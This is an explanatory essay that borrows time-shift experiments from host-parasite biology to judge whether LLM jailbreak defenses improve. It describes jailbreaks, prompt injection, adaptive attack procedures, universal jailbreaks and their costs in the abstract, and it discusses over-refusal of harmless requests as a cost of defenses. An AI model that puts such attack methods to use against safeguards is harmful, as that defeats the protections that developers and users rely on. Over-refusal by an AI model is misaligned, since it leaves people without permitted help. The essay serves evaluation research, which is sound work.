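# Time-shift experiments as a way to judge whether jailbreak defenses improve

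## What is a time-shift experiment, and why might jailbreak testing need one?

A time-shift experiment pairs attackers and defenders from different dates to measure change on each side separately. Evolutionary biologists devised it to study parasites and their hosts. Gaba and Ebert (2009), in *Time-shift experiments as a tool to study antagonistic coevolution*, describe testing a population from one moment against its opponent from that moment and from others. The design may also suit large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers build defenses against misuse, other people look for ways around those defenses, and both groups change their methods from year to year. Many studies measure how often attacks succeed against a particular model, but far fewer show whether defenses are getting better, because attack methods have also changed by the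 time a new model comes out.

### Attacks, defenses and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that someone, often a third party, plants in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text might be in an email or a web page that the model reads while doing a job for its user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by saying that a jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats those of the user.

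The most common defense is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Many developers add filters, which are separate programs that screen the user's message or the model's answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) covers both kinds and warns that attackers can target the filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Defenses can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be safe from jailbreaks but useless. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) makes the same point about a defender that never fails but turns away half of all benign requests.

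Jailbreak attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that a human or model judge counts as successful. Both the counting of attempts and the judging can cause problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 sampled responses per harmful request and its rival got one. A request with a 1 percent chance of getting through on each try will get through at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time, so the first method could look far stronger even if it was no better. An ASR therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the number of queries, the computing power or the expert hours that an attacker may use on one target.

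A judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are still 46 and 60 percent, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

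A static evaluation tests a defense with a fixed set of attack strings, meaning prompts that researchers can store and replay but that cannot change. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimizes against the particular defense under test. It comes from an attacker procedure: a person, program or trained model that makes new attacks and can adjust them to the target. The choice between static and adaptive testing can change the verdict on a defense. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some defenses with a low ASR on fixed templates had an ASR of up to 50 percent under adaptive attack. (The gap is not quite like for like. The static figures cover 420 attacked cases, while the adaptive ones cover a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, since running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much.)

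### The Red Queen problem

Suppose a company releases a new model and testers jailbreak it in 30 percent of attempts. A year later the company releases a successor with new defenses, testers use new attacks, and the rate is again 30 percent. Perhaps neither the defenses nor the attacks improved, or perhaps both improved by the same amount. In the first case the company's year of work achieved nothing, while in the second the rate would have been much higher without it.

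Each test of this sort matches a model with the attackers of its own day, so running more of them will not show whether defenses are improving. NIST cautions that evaluations measure vulnerability at one moment and that the assessment may change when someone develops new attacks. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations* similarly argues that running a fixed set of jailbreaks against a fixed model finds real weaknesses, but only for one snapshot of attacker and defender.

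In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described his team's two years of work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried, but he also thinks certain safeguards have improved quite a lot. He says his team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so its record of success doesn't show whether defenses improved.

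Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973 and named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* in whose country people have to keep running to stay in the same place. *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* (Brockhurst, 2010) explains how it applies to disease. When a parasite adapts, its host fares worse and then adapts in turn, so each side has to keep changing just to maintain its fitness. Someone who only counted infections every year might see a steady number and conclude that nothing was evolving.

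Biologists address this by holding one side fixed and varying the date of the other. If parasites from one year infect hosts from a later year less often than they infected hosts from their own year, the hosts have changed, since the parasites have not. Brockhurst calls a laboratory freezer full of old microbes the next best thing to time travel. Other researchers revive hosts or parasites from natural banks of seeds, eggs or spores, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015).

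Time-shift experiments can reveal two different patterns behind a flat line. In arms race dynamics, each side accumulates lasting gains, so later attackers beat earlier defenders and later defenders resist earlier attackers. In fluctuating selection dynamics, each side keeps switching to counter whatever is currently common on the other, and neither makes lasting gains.

### Two matrices with the same diagonal

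A made-up example shows how the two patterns would look in jailbreak testing. An attacker-by-defender matrix is a table of success rates with attackers in rows and defenders in columns, both in date order. The time shift of a cell is the attacker's date minus the defender's date, so attackers from 2026 facing a model from 2024 have a time shift of plus two years. The diagonal cells hold contemporary pairings, where the time shift is zero. The harmful requests, the judge and the attack budget are the same in every cell. All figures are percentages.

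Matrix one:

| | 2024 defender | 2025 defender | 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attackers | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 attackers | 56 | 30 | 12 |
| 2026 attackers | 79 | 56 | 30 |

Matrix two:

| | 2024 defender | 2025 defender | 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attackers | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| 2025 attackers | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| 2026 attackers | 30 | 12 | 30 |

Ordinary testing at release would fill in only the diagonal, and the diagonal is 30, 30, 30 in both.

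In the top row of matrix one, the 2024 attackers succeed 30 percent of the time against the 2024 model, 12 percent against the 2025 model and 5 percent against the 2026 model. The attackers are the same throughout, so the fall must be due to changes in the defenders. In the first column, the 2024 model is held fixed while the attackers change. Success against it rises from 30 percent for the 2024 attackers to 56 percent for the 2025 attackers and 79 percent for the 2026 attackers, and this rise must be due to changes in the attackers.

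The numbers in matrix one follow a simple rule, apart from rounding. A 30 percent chance of success is the same as odds of 3 to 7. Each year of progress by attackers multiplies those odds by three, and each year of progress by defenders divides them by three:

odds of success = (3/7) × 3^(attacker's year − defender's year)

On the diagonal, where attacks are paired with defenses from the same time, the exponent is zero, so the rate of progress doesn't affect the result. The diagonal would be 30 percent whether both sides improved tenfold a year or neither improved at all, though if neither improved, all nine cells would be 30 percent. Testing only contemporary pairings, however many, therefore cannot show whether both sides are stagnating or improving at similar rates.

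In matrix two, the top row is 30, 12, 30. The 2025 defender resists the 2024 attackers well, but the 2026 defender has lost that resistance. This could happen with just two kinds of attack, A and B. The 2024 attackers use A. In 2025 the developer blocks A in a way that makes the model more vulnerable to B, so attackers switch to B. The developer then blocks B but lets A back in, and attackers return to A. After both changes, the 2026 defender has the same weaknesses as the 2024 defender.

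The first two cells of the top row are identical in the two matrices. A tester who replayed the 2024 attacks on the 2025 model would see the rate drop from 30 to 12 percent either way, and might reasonably report that defenses had improved. With only two years of data, the cell that gives the game away is the one where newer attackers meet the older model: 56 percent in matrix one, 12 percent in matrix two. Replaying old attacks on new models never fills that cell. (Real success rates also carry sampling error, so telling the two patterns apart would take more care than it does here.)

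Freezing one side can also change the results in practice. *CoDeL* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other to protect AI agents from prompt injection. When both sides learned, ASR fell from about 29 to 3 percent over ten rounds. When the defender was frozen and only the attacker learned, ASR rose from about 27 to 66 percent. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the attacker was a poor learner. Neither run is a time-shift test, however. Measuring how strong the attackers in the first run had become would require saving the attacker from each round and testing it against the defenders from all the other rounds.

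### Three meanings of "improving"

People who say jailbreak defenses are improving may mean any of three things, and a defense can improve in one sense but not in the others.

Resistance to old attacks is the easiest kind of improvement to check, and it appears in a matrix as falling numbers along an early row. Researchers often test new defenses this way, and Nasr and colleagues complain that it is now common to reuse fixed sets of prompts that worked on some earlier model when they were first published. But a developer can block known prompts without making the model much harder to attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) avoided copying most public jailbreaks word for word because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared ones. Instead, they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording. Resistance to old attacks is still worth having,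 because an attacker with little skill will probably start with whatever is already public, and some recent systems are still vulnerable to those attacks.

Resistance to new attacks is a harder test, since the attackers come from the defender's own date or later and may have had time to study it. Whether defenses have improved on this test depends on the comparison. In matrix one, the 2026 attackers succeed 30 percent of the time against the 2026 defender and 79 percent of the time against the 2024 defender, so a buyer choosing between the two is better off with the newer one. But the newer model does no better against attackers from its own year than the older one did against attackers from its year. Its protection doesn't last any longer either, since attacks succeed 56 percent of the time against both the 2024 and 2025 defenders a year after each was released. A regulator asking whether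 newly released models are becoming harder to jailbreak would therefore find no progress in these figures.

In the third sense, attacks may still succeed but take more time, money or skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In both, testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for questions about biological misuse. The jailbreak for the first system took 10 minutes of expert time and used a publicly known weakness, while the one for the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Counting only how many models were broken would score the two systems the same, although the second took roughly 40 times as much expert time. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak through random combinations of known techniques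 cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those models.

Measuring how long a jailbreak takes has a Red Queen problem too, however. The 10-minute and seven-hour figures each come from attacks on models that were current at the time, and Davies says his team was improving throughout. If so, seven hours may understate how much the defenses gained. Later figures are even harder to interpret. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This isn't directly comparable to the seven hours, which was for biological misuse, the area developers tend to guard most heavily. On one model that Davies described, biological requests took about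 five hours to unlock and other harmful requests about ten minutes. Six hours for hacking tips could therefore be a large advance on earlier models. To find out, the team would have to use its current skills to seek the same hacking tips from an older model.

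## How do biologists tell an arms race from a cycle?

Biologists tell an arms race from a cycle by how the parasites' success changes with the time shift. In an arms race, parasites from further in the host's future do better. In fluctuating selection, which produces cycles, their success rises and falls. A researcher who samples only a rising stretch of a cycle will see a pattern that looks just like an arms race, so much of the difficulty is in choosing how far apart to take the samples.

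Arms races and cycles come from different kinds of natural selection. In an arms race, mutations that let a parasite infect more hosts spread through the whole population one after another, and hosts acquire broader resistance in the same way. In a cycle, which comes from fluctuating selection, each type of parasite can infect only certain types of host. Parasites that infect the most common hosts flourish, those hosts become rarer, and the advantage passes to parasites that infect another type. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because a type does worse the more common it is. As *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* points out, researchers can measure the difference, because the range of opponents each type can beat widens during an arms race but stays the same during a cycle.

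### Phages from the future

The best-known example of an arms race involves bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2 evolved together in the laboratory. They froze samples along the way and later tested phages from one date on bacteria from another.

*Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) revisited these results. Experimenters keep such cultures going by regularly moving a little of each one into fresh medium, and two of these transfers take about 14 bacterial generations. Phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, while phages from two transfers later infected more. Buckling and Rainey also tested shifts of tens of transfers,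 and the results still fitted an arms race.

*Using Microbial Microcosms* describes a follow-up experiment from 2003, in which Michael Brockhurst and his colleagues froze samples of bacteria and phages every two days for several weeks. In nearly all cases, future phages infected present-day bacteria better than present-day phages did, and past phages did worst. When the researchers held the phages constant and varied the bacteria, the future bacteria were usually the most resistant, so both sides were gaining. Later genetic work suggested that the phages improved by repeatedly evolving shorter tail fibers, the leg-like parts that grip a bacterium. Shorter fibers presumably let them attach deeper in the bacterium's surface. However, the 2003 experiment used shifts of only two time steps, and a slow cycle could produce the same result over that span. The longer shifts in Buckling and Rainey's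 data are better evidence of an arms race.

A time-shift experiment shows that a population changed, but the change might have nothing to do with its opponent, since bacteria in a test tube also adapt to the conditions in the tube. In *Experimental coevolution of species interactions*, Brockhurst and Koskella (2013) explain that researchers can control for this by running populations in which only one side evolves, while regularly replacing the other side with copies of its ancestor. In one such comparison, the genome of phage Φ2 evolved twice as fast against bacteria that could evolve as against bacteria that could not.

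### Parasites from pond mud

In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues reported a very different pattern in a natural population. They studied the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects it and stops it from reproducing. Both leave dormant forms that can survive for decades in the mud at the bottom of ponds.

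The researchers took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut them into layers 2 cm thick. Each layer covered about two to four years, and the deepest was between 29 and 39 years old. They hatched *Daphnia* from the dormant eggs in each layer and recovered parasites by exposing other *Daphnia* to the mud. They then exposed the hosts from each layer to parasites from the layer below (past), the same layer (contemporary) and the layer above (future). After about three and a half weeks, they counted how many hosts were infected.

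On average, past parasites infected 55% of the hosts, contemporary parasites 65% and future parasites 57%. The parasites seem to have adapted to whichever hosts were common in their own time, then lost that adaptation as the hosts changed. In an arms race, the future parasites would have infected the most hosts.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. For the two cores together, the effect of time shift had a P value of 0.05, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about one time in 20 if time shift made no difference. Contemporary parasites beat past ones in 10 of the 13 layers that allowed the comparison and beat future ones in 11. The size and direction of the effect also varied greatly between layers (P < 0.0001).

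The two cores also gave different results. For one core, the researchers used three parasite isolates (separate samples of the parasite) from each layer. The effect was fairly clear (P = 0.01), and the odds of infection were 1.9 times as high for contemporary parasites as for past ones and 1.7 times as high as for future ones. For the other core, they used more host clones but only one parasite isolate per layer, and they found no significant effect of time shift. Contemporary parasites did best in only four of six layers. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that isolates from the same layer vary too much for a single one to represent it. This is plausible, but the evidence for a cycle still comes mainly from one core. A single jailbreak may likewise be too small a sample to represent a whole year's attacks.

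The researchers also measured the effects of infection. When they paired hosts with parasites from the same period, the share of infected hosts showed no trend over the decades (P = 0.59), but parasites from more recent layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. The researchers think the parasites were adapting to their hosts. But because these figures come only from same-period pairings, it is also possible that the hosts were becoming less able to tolerate infection. Similarly, the number of successful jailbreaks against a language model could stay level while the answers they produced became more dangerous.

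### A model of the cycle

Gandon and colleagues built a simple model to show what a time-shift experiment would find if hosts and parasites were cycling. Suppose there are two types of host and two types of parasite, and each parasite can infect only the host type that matches it. Let h(t) be the share of hosts that are of type 1 at time t, and let p(t) be the share of parasites that can infect type 1. Both shares rise and fall around one half:

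h(t) = 1/2 + A sin(Bt)

p(t) = 1/2 + A′ sin(Bt − C)

The amplitudes A and A′ are how far the host and parasite shares swing above and below one half. B sets the speed of the cycle, whose length is T = 2π/B. C is the angle by which the parasites lag behind the hosts, which corresponds to a delay of CT/2π. The parasites lag because a host type has to become common before the parasites that infect it can spread.

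Now take hosts from time t and parasites from time t + D, where D is the time shift. A parasite that meets a random host succeeds if the two match. They can match as type 1, with probability h × p, or as type 2, with probability (1 − h) × (1 − p). Adding these together and substituting the two sine waves gives:

chance of infection = 1/2 + 2AA′ sin(Bt) sin(B(t + D) − C)

This still depends on when in the cycle the researcher happened to take the hosts. Averaging over a whole cycle removes that dependence. The product of two sine waves of the same length averages out to half the cosine of the angle between them, and here the angle is C − BD, so:

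W(D) = 1/2 + AA′ cos(C − BD)

W is the average success of parasites at time shift D. (Gandon and colleagues start from twice the product of h and p, which has the same average over a full cycle.) The cosine is largest when C − BD is zero, that is, when the time shift equals the lag, so parasites do best against hosts from slightly before their own time.

Real samples often mix organisms from different dates, as a layer of mud does. If each sample covers a window of length G, the highs and lows within the window partly cancel. Averaging a sine wave over such a window multiplies its height by sin(BG/2)/(BG/2). This happens once for the hosts and once for the parasites, so the factor appears squared in the full formula:

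W(D,G) = 1/2 + AA′ cos(C − BD) × [sin(BG/2)/(BG/2)]²

When the window is very short, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and can be ignored.

### The same cycle at four spacings

Suppose the cycle lasts 12 months, A and A′ are both 0.3, and C is π/4, which makes the lag 1.5 months. A researcher tests one past, one contemporary and one future group of parasites, equally spaced in time. Each sample comes from a single moment, without pooling. The table gives the average share of hosts infected for four choices of spacing.

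| Months between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | steady rise |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | contemporary peak |
| 10.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 | steady fall |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | no change |

All four rows describe the same hosts and parasites. At 1.5 months, the researcher would probably report an arms race. At six months, the results have the same shape as those for *Daphnia*. At 10.5 months, the parasites seem to get worse with time because the past sample was taken near the previous peak of the cycle. At 12 months, nothing seems to evolve because every sample comes from the same point in the cycle.

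The model also gives the exact spacings at which contemporary parasites do best. In this example success peaks at a shift of plus 1.5 months, and contemporary parasites are 1.5 months short of that peak. Future parasites do worse than contemporary ones only if they are more than 1.5 months beyond the peak, so the shift must be longer than three months. Past parasites do worse only if they stay more than 1.5 months away from the previous peak, which was at minus 10.5 months, so the shift must be shorter than nine. Within a single cycle, the general condition is:

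C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π

No spacing can meet this condition unless C is less than π/2, meaning that the parasites lag behind the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues therefore conclude from the *Daphnia* data that the parasites were following the hosts closely, if contemporary parasites really did best and the model is roughly right. The parasites may have had shorter generations, been under stronger selection or had more genetic variation. The inference depends on a very simple model, with two types on each side and perfectly regular cycles, but it shows that a time-shift experiment can reveal something about the relative speed of the two sides as well as the kind of pattern.

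Nobody knows the length of the cycle beforehand, so one spacing is not enough. A researcher who sampled every 1.5 months for two years would see the whole wave. Several unequal gaps would also help, since they can't all line up with the same point in the cycle. If success falls again at long shifts, the parasites' gains did not last, which rules out a steady arms race, but if success keeps rising, the cause could still be a cycle longer than the whole study.

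Samples from the distant past can be especially useful because they show whether a defender has lost resistance it once had. Gandon and colleagues discuss a patient with chronic hepatitis C. Doctors had sampled the patient's virus and blood plasma over 14 years. Plasma from 1990 neutralized neither the 1977 virus nor the 1990 virus. Plasma from a year later neutralized the 1990 virus but not the 1977 virus. Testing the later plasma on the 1990 virus alone would have shown only that the patient's defenses had improved.

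*Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (Muthupandiyan and Yin, 2026) describes a similar case. Defective interfering particles are incomplete viruses that can copy themselves only by exploiting intact ones. In a time-shift experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, the virus resisted particles from its own time but was vulnerable to those from its future and distant past. Muthupandiyan and Yin call this transient resistance.

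### Pooling samples

Pooling hosts or parasites from different times makes a cycle harder to detect. In the 12-month example with samples six months apart, the infected shares are 0.44, 0.56 and 0.44 if each sample comes from a single moment. They become 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45 if each sample mixes three months, and 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47 if it mixes six. If it mixes 12 months, every share is 0.50 because each sample contains a complete cycle. Pooling over six months shrinks the difference in infected share between contemporary and past parasites by about 60 percent, so detecting it would take roughly six times as many trials.

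Decaestecker and colleagues had noticed that sampling could change the pattern. They simulated hosts and parasites with four types each. When they measured infection one generation at a time, parasites from the near future did best, but when they averaged over 11 generations, contemporary parasites did. This matched the result from the mud, where a layer may hold 10 to 20 generations of *Daphnia*. Averaging over more generations gradually erased the pattern.

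Gandon and colleagues think these simulations combined two effects. The past and future samples came from neighboring layers, so a thicker layer increased both the pooling and the time shift. In their formula, pooling (G) only flattens the wave, while the time shift (D) determines which point on the wave the researcher sees. On this account, the contemporary parasites did best because the samples were further apart in time, and pooling only reduced their lead.

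A dataset of jailbreak prompts collected over two years is also a pooled sample. If attackers had switched between two methods every few months, a test using the whole dataset could give every model a similar score, even if each model was strong against one method and weak against the other.

### Four years of horse chestnut leaves

Studies of the microbes inside horse chestnut leaves show that a study's length can affect its conclusion. In 2011 researchers collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park in June, July, August and September. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (Koskella and Parr, 2015) reports tests of 768 bacterial isolates from the September leaves against phages from all four months. The bacteria resisted phages from every earlier month better than phages from September, which looks like an arms race.

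Old phages might fail simply because there were fewer of them in June or July, or because they had deteriorated in storage. To check this, Koskella and Parr tested the July phages on both July and September bacteria. The September bacteria resisted them better, which shows that the bacteria had become more resistant over the summer.

Koskella's results for the phages looked more like a cycle. September phages were best at infecting bacteria from a month earlier and worse at infecting those from the start of the season. One possible explanation was that bacterial resistance also fades, but over more than one summer. In that case, the apparent arms race would be just the rising part of a slow cycle.

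Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, tested this by extending the study to four years. They isolated 3,072 bacteria from leaves of the same eight trees, collected near the end of each growing season from 2011 to 2014. They tested each bacterium against phages from the same tree from all four years, making 12,288 pairings. Bacteria from 2013 and 2014 still tended to resist past phages better than contemporary or future ones. Phages from 2013 and 2014 were worse at infecting bacteria from the distant past than bacteria from their own year. Dewald-Wang and colleagues concluded that the difference between bacteria and phages was real, and that theories of coevolution should allow bacteria to follow an arms race while their phages follow a cycle.

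The results look less favorable to the bacteria when read as an attacker-by-defender matrix. The finding about bacterial resistance compares phages against the same bacteria, so it shows only that later phages were stronger. Later bacteria did worse against the same phages. Overall resistance also declined somewhat from year to year, even when the researchers left out the 2011 bacteria, which had resisted almost everything. The gain that Koskella and Parr found between July and September therefore doesn't seem to have accumulated over the following years, though someone who studied only the summer of 2011 could reasonably have expected it to.

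The four-year results warrant caution because they depend on a small number of infections. Only 163 of the bacteria, about 5 percent, were susceptible to any of the phage samples. Phages also lose strength in the refrigerator, which could make old ones look weaker than they originally were. Dewald-Wang and colleagues repeated the resistance analysis without the 2011 phages and got similar results, but storage could still have affected the phages from later years.

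The mix of species can also affect the result. Phages from one tree in 2013 were better at infecting past *Pseudomonas* than contemporary *Pseudomonas*, as in an arms race. When the researchers counted all the bacteria from that tree, the phages' success dropped sharply on the 2011 sample, which suggests a cycle. The likely reason is that this sample contained no *Pseudomonas*, so most of the bacteria the phages could infect were missing. A jailbreak score could be misleading in the same way if the mix of harmful requests differed between years.

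### When arms races slow down

An arms race can turn into a cycle. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Alex Hall and colleagues studied the same bacterium and phage as Buckling and Rainey, but for longer. Their experiment ran for sixty rounds, according to the review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*. The arms race slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important.

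Hall and colleagues attribute this to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. A bacterium often resists phages by altering proteins on its surface, but it may need those proteins to take in nutrients or to move. Each further mutation can add to the harm, until broader resistance does the bacterium more harm than good. The other possibility is that no useful mutations were left. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* gives a reason to doubt that. Resistance and infectivity leveled off at intermediate values, even though some of the populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium. These generalists did not take over, presumably because the disadvantages were too great.

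Resistance to one opponent can also create a weakness to another. Brockhurst and Koskella cite experiments in which the marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus* evolved resistance to one phage and became more susceptible to a different one. The second made-up jailbreak matrix assumed this kind of trade-off. Over-refusal might similarly be a growing drawback of broad resistance in language models, though human attackers and developers can respond in ways that microbes can't.

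If fitness penalties determine which pattern appears, changing them should change the pattern, and several experiments suggest that it does. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that bacteria and phages with more nutrients coevolved more like an arms race, probably because resistance reduces fitness less when food is plentiful. The standard example of an arms race comes from *P. fluorescens* and Φ2, but in soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, this pair showed fluctuating selection from the early stages, according to Brockhurst and Koskella.

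Many biologists now treat arms races and cycles as ends of a continuum. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* notes that the pattern can differ even between replicate populations in the same experiment. It may also differ between patients with the same disease. In *Host-pathogen coevolution and the emergence of broadly neutralizing antibodies in chronic infections*, Nourmohammad, Otwinowski and Plotkin (2015) analyzed time-shift tests of viruses and antibodies from two people with HIV and inferred that the infections were in qualitatively different states.

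Arms races can also end because one side wins. In *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, Common, Morley and colleagues (2019) grew phages with a bacterium whose CRISPR immune system stores fragments of phage DNA and uses them to recognize later infections. They tested eight populations on days 1, 4 and 9. The average bacterium resisted 1 percent of the phages in its population on day 1, 67 percent on day 4 and 99 percent on day 9. The average phage could infect 29 percent of the bacteria on day 1 and 57 percent on day 4, but then stopped improving. By day 16 the phages had died out in 44 of the 48 populations in the wider experiment.

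Nine days is a short window, so Common and colleagues also used a method from Hall's study that looks for fluctuating selection within the samples. In an arms race, phages from the future should be more dangerous to every bacterial clone. Under fluctuating selection, one clone might be most vulnerable to future phages and another to past ones. The method divides how much the effect of the phages' date varies between clones by how much the date matters overall. A larger ratio indicates a greater role for fluctuating selection. The method can detect differences that an average over all the clones would hide, but researchers must test each clone separately.

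## How far does the host-parasite comparison fit attackers and language models?

The comparison is more useful for designing a time-shift experiment than for predicting its result. Nearly everything in the biologists' setup has a counterpart in jailbreak testing. But human attackers don't lose old methods the way parasites do, so some cells of the matrix mean something different. Companies also switch off old models, so other cells may stay empty.

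### Matching the parts

In jailbreak testing, the host is a model as it stood on a particular date, together with its filters. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a commercial chatbot often combines a language model with other parts, which may include filters, search tools and a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message). Outsiders can test whether the whole system became harder to jailbreak, but they can't attribute the gain to the model's training because they can't tell which part caused a refusal. Davies says that safeguards perform very differently depending on how a company gives users access to a model, so the same weights can also make two different hosts.

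The parasite corresponds to either an attack string or an attacker procedure. The freezer corresponds to stored weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior. Weights keep better than phages, which weaken in storage, although Michaelov and colleagues note that hardware and software versions can still affect a model's output.

Over-refusal in a model corresponds to the disadvantage that bacteria incur by resisting phages. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and guarding models against each other, deliberately penalizes guards that block too much. The attackers score only by drawing out harmful answers, so training gives them no incentive to write harmless requests. *Peer Pressure* therefore adds difficult harmless requests from a stored collection.

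A bacterial arms race can slow as the harmful side effects of resistance grow, but a developer might find a way to reduce jailbreaks and over-refusal together. In that case, the race with attackers need not slow for the same reason.

Attackers face trade-offs too. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* points out that a jailbreak that always works is still weak if it is easy to detect. It proposes measuring how much a defense reduces an attacker's success by subtracting the attacker's success against the defended model from its success against an undefended one. The paper reports no experiment with this measure, but a tester could easily add an undefended model to a time-shift matrix as an extra column.

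### Replaying a string and rerunning a procedure

A frozen phage is more like an attack string than a procedure for finding one. It either infects a bacterium or doesn't, and the test normally ends before the phage can evolve. Replaying attack strings from 2024 on a 2026 model shows whether those prompts still work, while rerunning a 2024 procedure on it shows whether the procedure can still find a prompt that works.

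Suppose a program from 2024 rewrites a harmful request up to 100 times and keeps any version that gets an answer. The prompts it found in 2024 all fail on the 2026 model, but that would happen whether the model resists the program's method or only blocks the old wordings. Running the program again on the 2026 model helps separate the two cases. If it finds new prompts that work within 100 tries, the developer has blocked the old wordings and left the underlying weakness in place. If it finds none, the model resists the method, at least within 100 tries.

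Researchers already use old attack procedures to measure robustness. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) observes that they still test with the original GCG, a program that automatically searches for text to add to a harmful request, even though later versions work slightly better. Keeping the weaker original helps in tracking defenders over time, because an attacker that improves every year can't serve as a fixed reference.

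However, an attack procedure is harder to preserve than a fixed prompt. If a program from 2024 uses a language model to write its prompts, the tester has to store that model along with the code and keep the attack budget the same. If the tester substitutes a newer model, the attacker no longer dates from 2024. A tester can't preserve a human attacker this way, because someone who jailbroke models in 2024 and tries again in 2026 has had two years to learn. Only the prompts that person wrote and the methods they recorded in 2024 still represent the earlier attacker.

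### One row, one column or the whole table

Gandon and colleagues describe how researchers used fixed references to track myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits. The researchers tested virus strains from different years on one reference line of rabbits, then tested wild rabbits from different years against reference strains of the virus. In an attacker-by-defender matrix, the reference rabbits would form one column and each reference strain would form one row.

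Rerunning a red-teaming dataset (a stored collection of attack prompts) on newer models also fills one row. In the first made-up matrix, where both sides improved, that would be the top row (30, 12 and 5 percent). The row shows how defenders changed against those attacks but contains no information about newer attacks.

In an adaptive evaluation, testers try whatever might break one particular model, so they search a single column of the matrix for its highest value. That value can rise after the test. In the same matrix, attackers succeed 30 percent of the time against the 2025 defender in 2025 and 56 percent a year later. Reports of adaptive results therefore need to date the attackers as well as the model.

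A time-shift experiment tests attackers from every period on models from every period. A smaller experiment could run only today's strongest attackers on both old and new models. In the first matrix, the 2026 attackers would score 79, 56 and 30 percent, from the oldest models to the newest, which shows that the defenders improved. But these scores could be the same even if attackers hadn't improved since 2024, so measuring how fast attackers are improving also requires testing older attackers.

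*Hardening Agentic Web Populations* also proposes a cross-play matrix, a table of every attacker's score against every defender. But its attackers and defenders all come from the same generation, so the whole table would fit inside one diagonal cell of a time-shift matrix. Averaging over many opponents is still a useful precaution, because an attacker that has specialized in beating one opponent may look stronger than it is. The drawback is the amount of testing required. Five attackers and five defenders make 25 pairings, and 200 harmful requests per pairing make 5,000 attacked tasks, some of which may take many queries.

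### Attackers who keep old tricks

In a biological cycle, a parasite population may lose the ability to infect a type of host that has become rare. A human attacker who learns a new method still has the old one, and saving a prompt takes almost no effort. If attackers never forget a method and always have the resources to try every one they know, their success can't fall from one row to the next within a column.

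This changes what a cycle would look like. The second made-up matrix assumed that attackers switched between methods A and B as developers blocked one and let the other back in. Suppose the attackers learn B in 2025 but keep A, and use whichever works better on each model:

| | 2024 defender | 2025 defender | 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attackers | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| 2025 attackers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
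| 2026 attackers | 30 | 30 | 30 |

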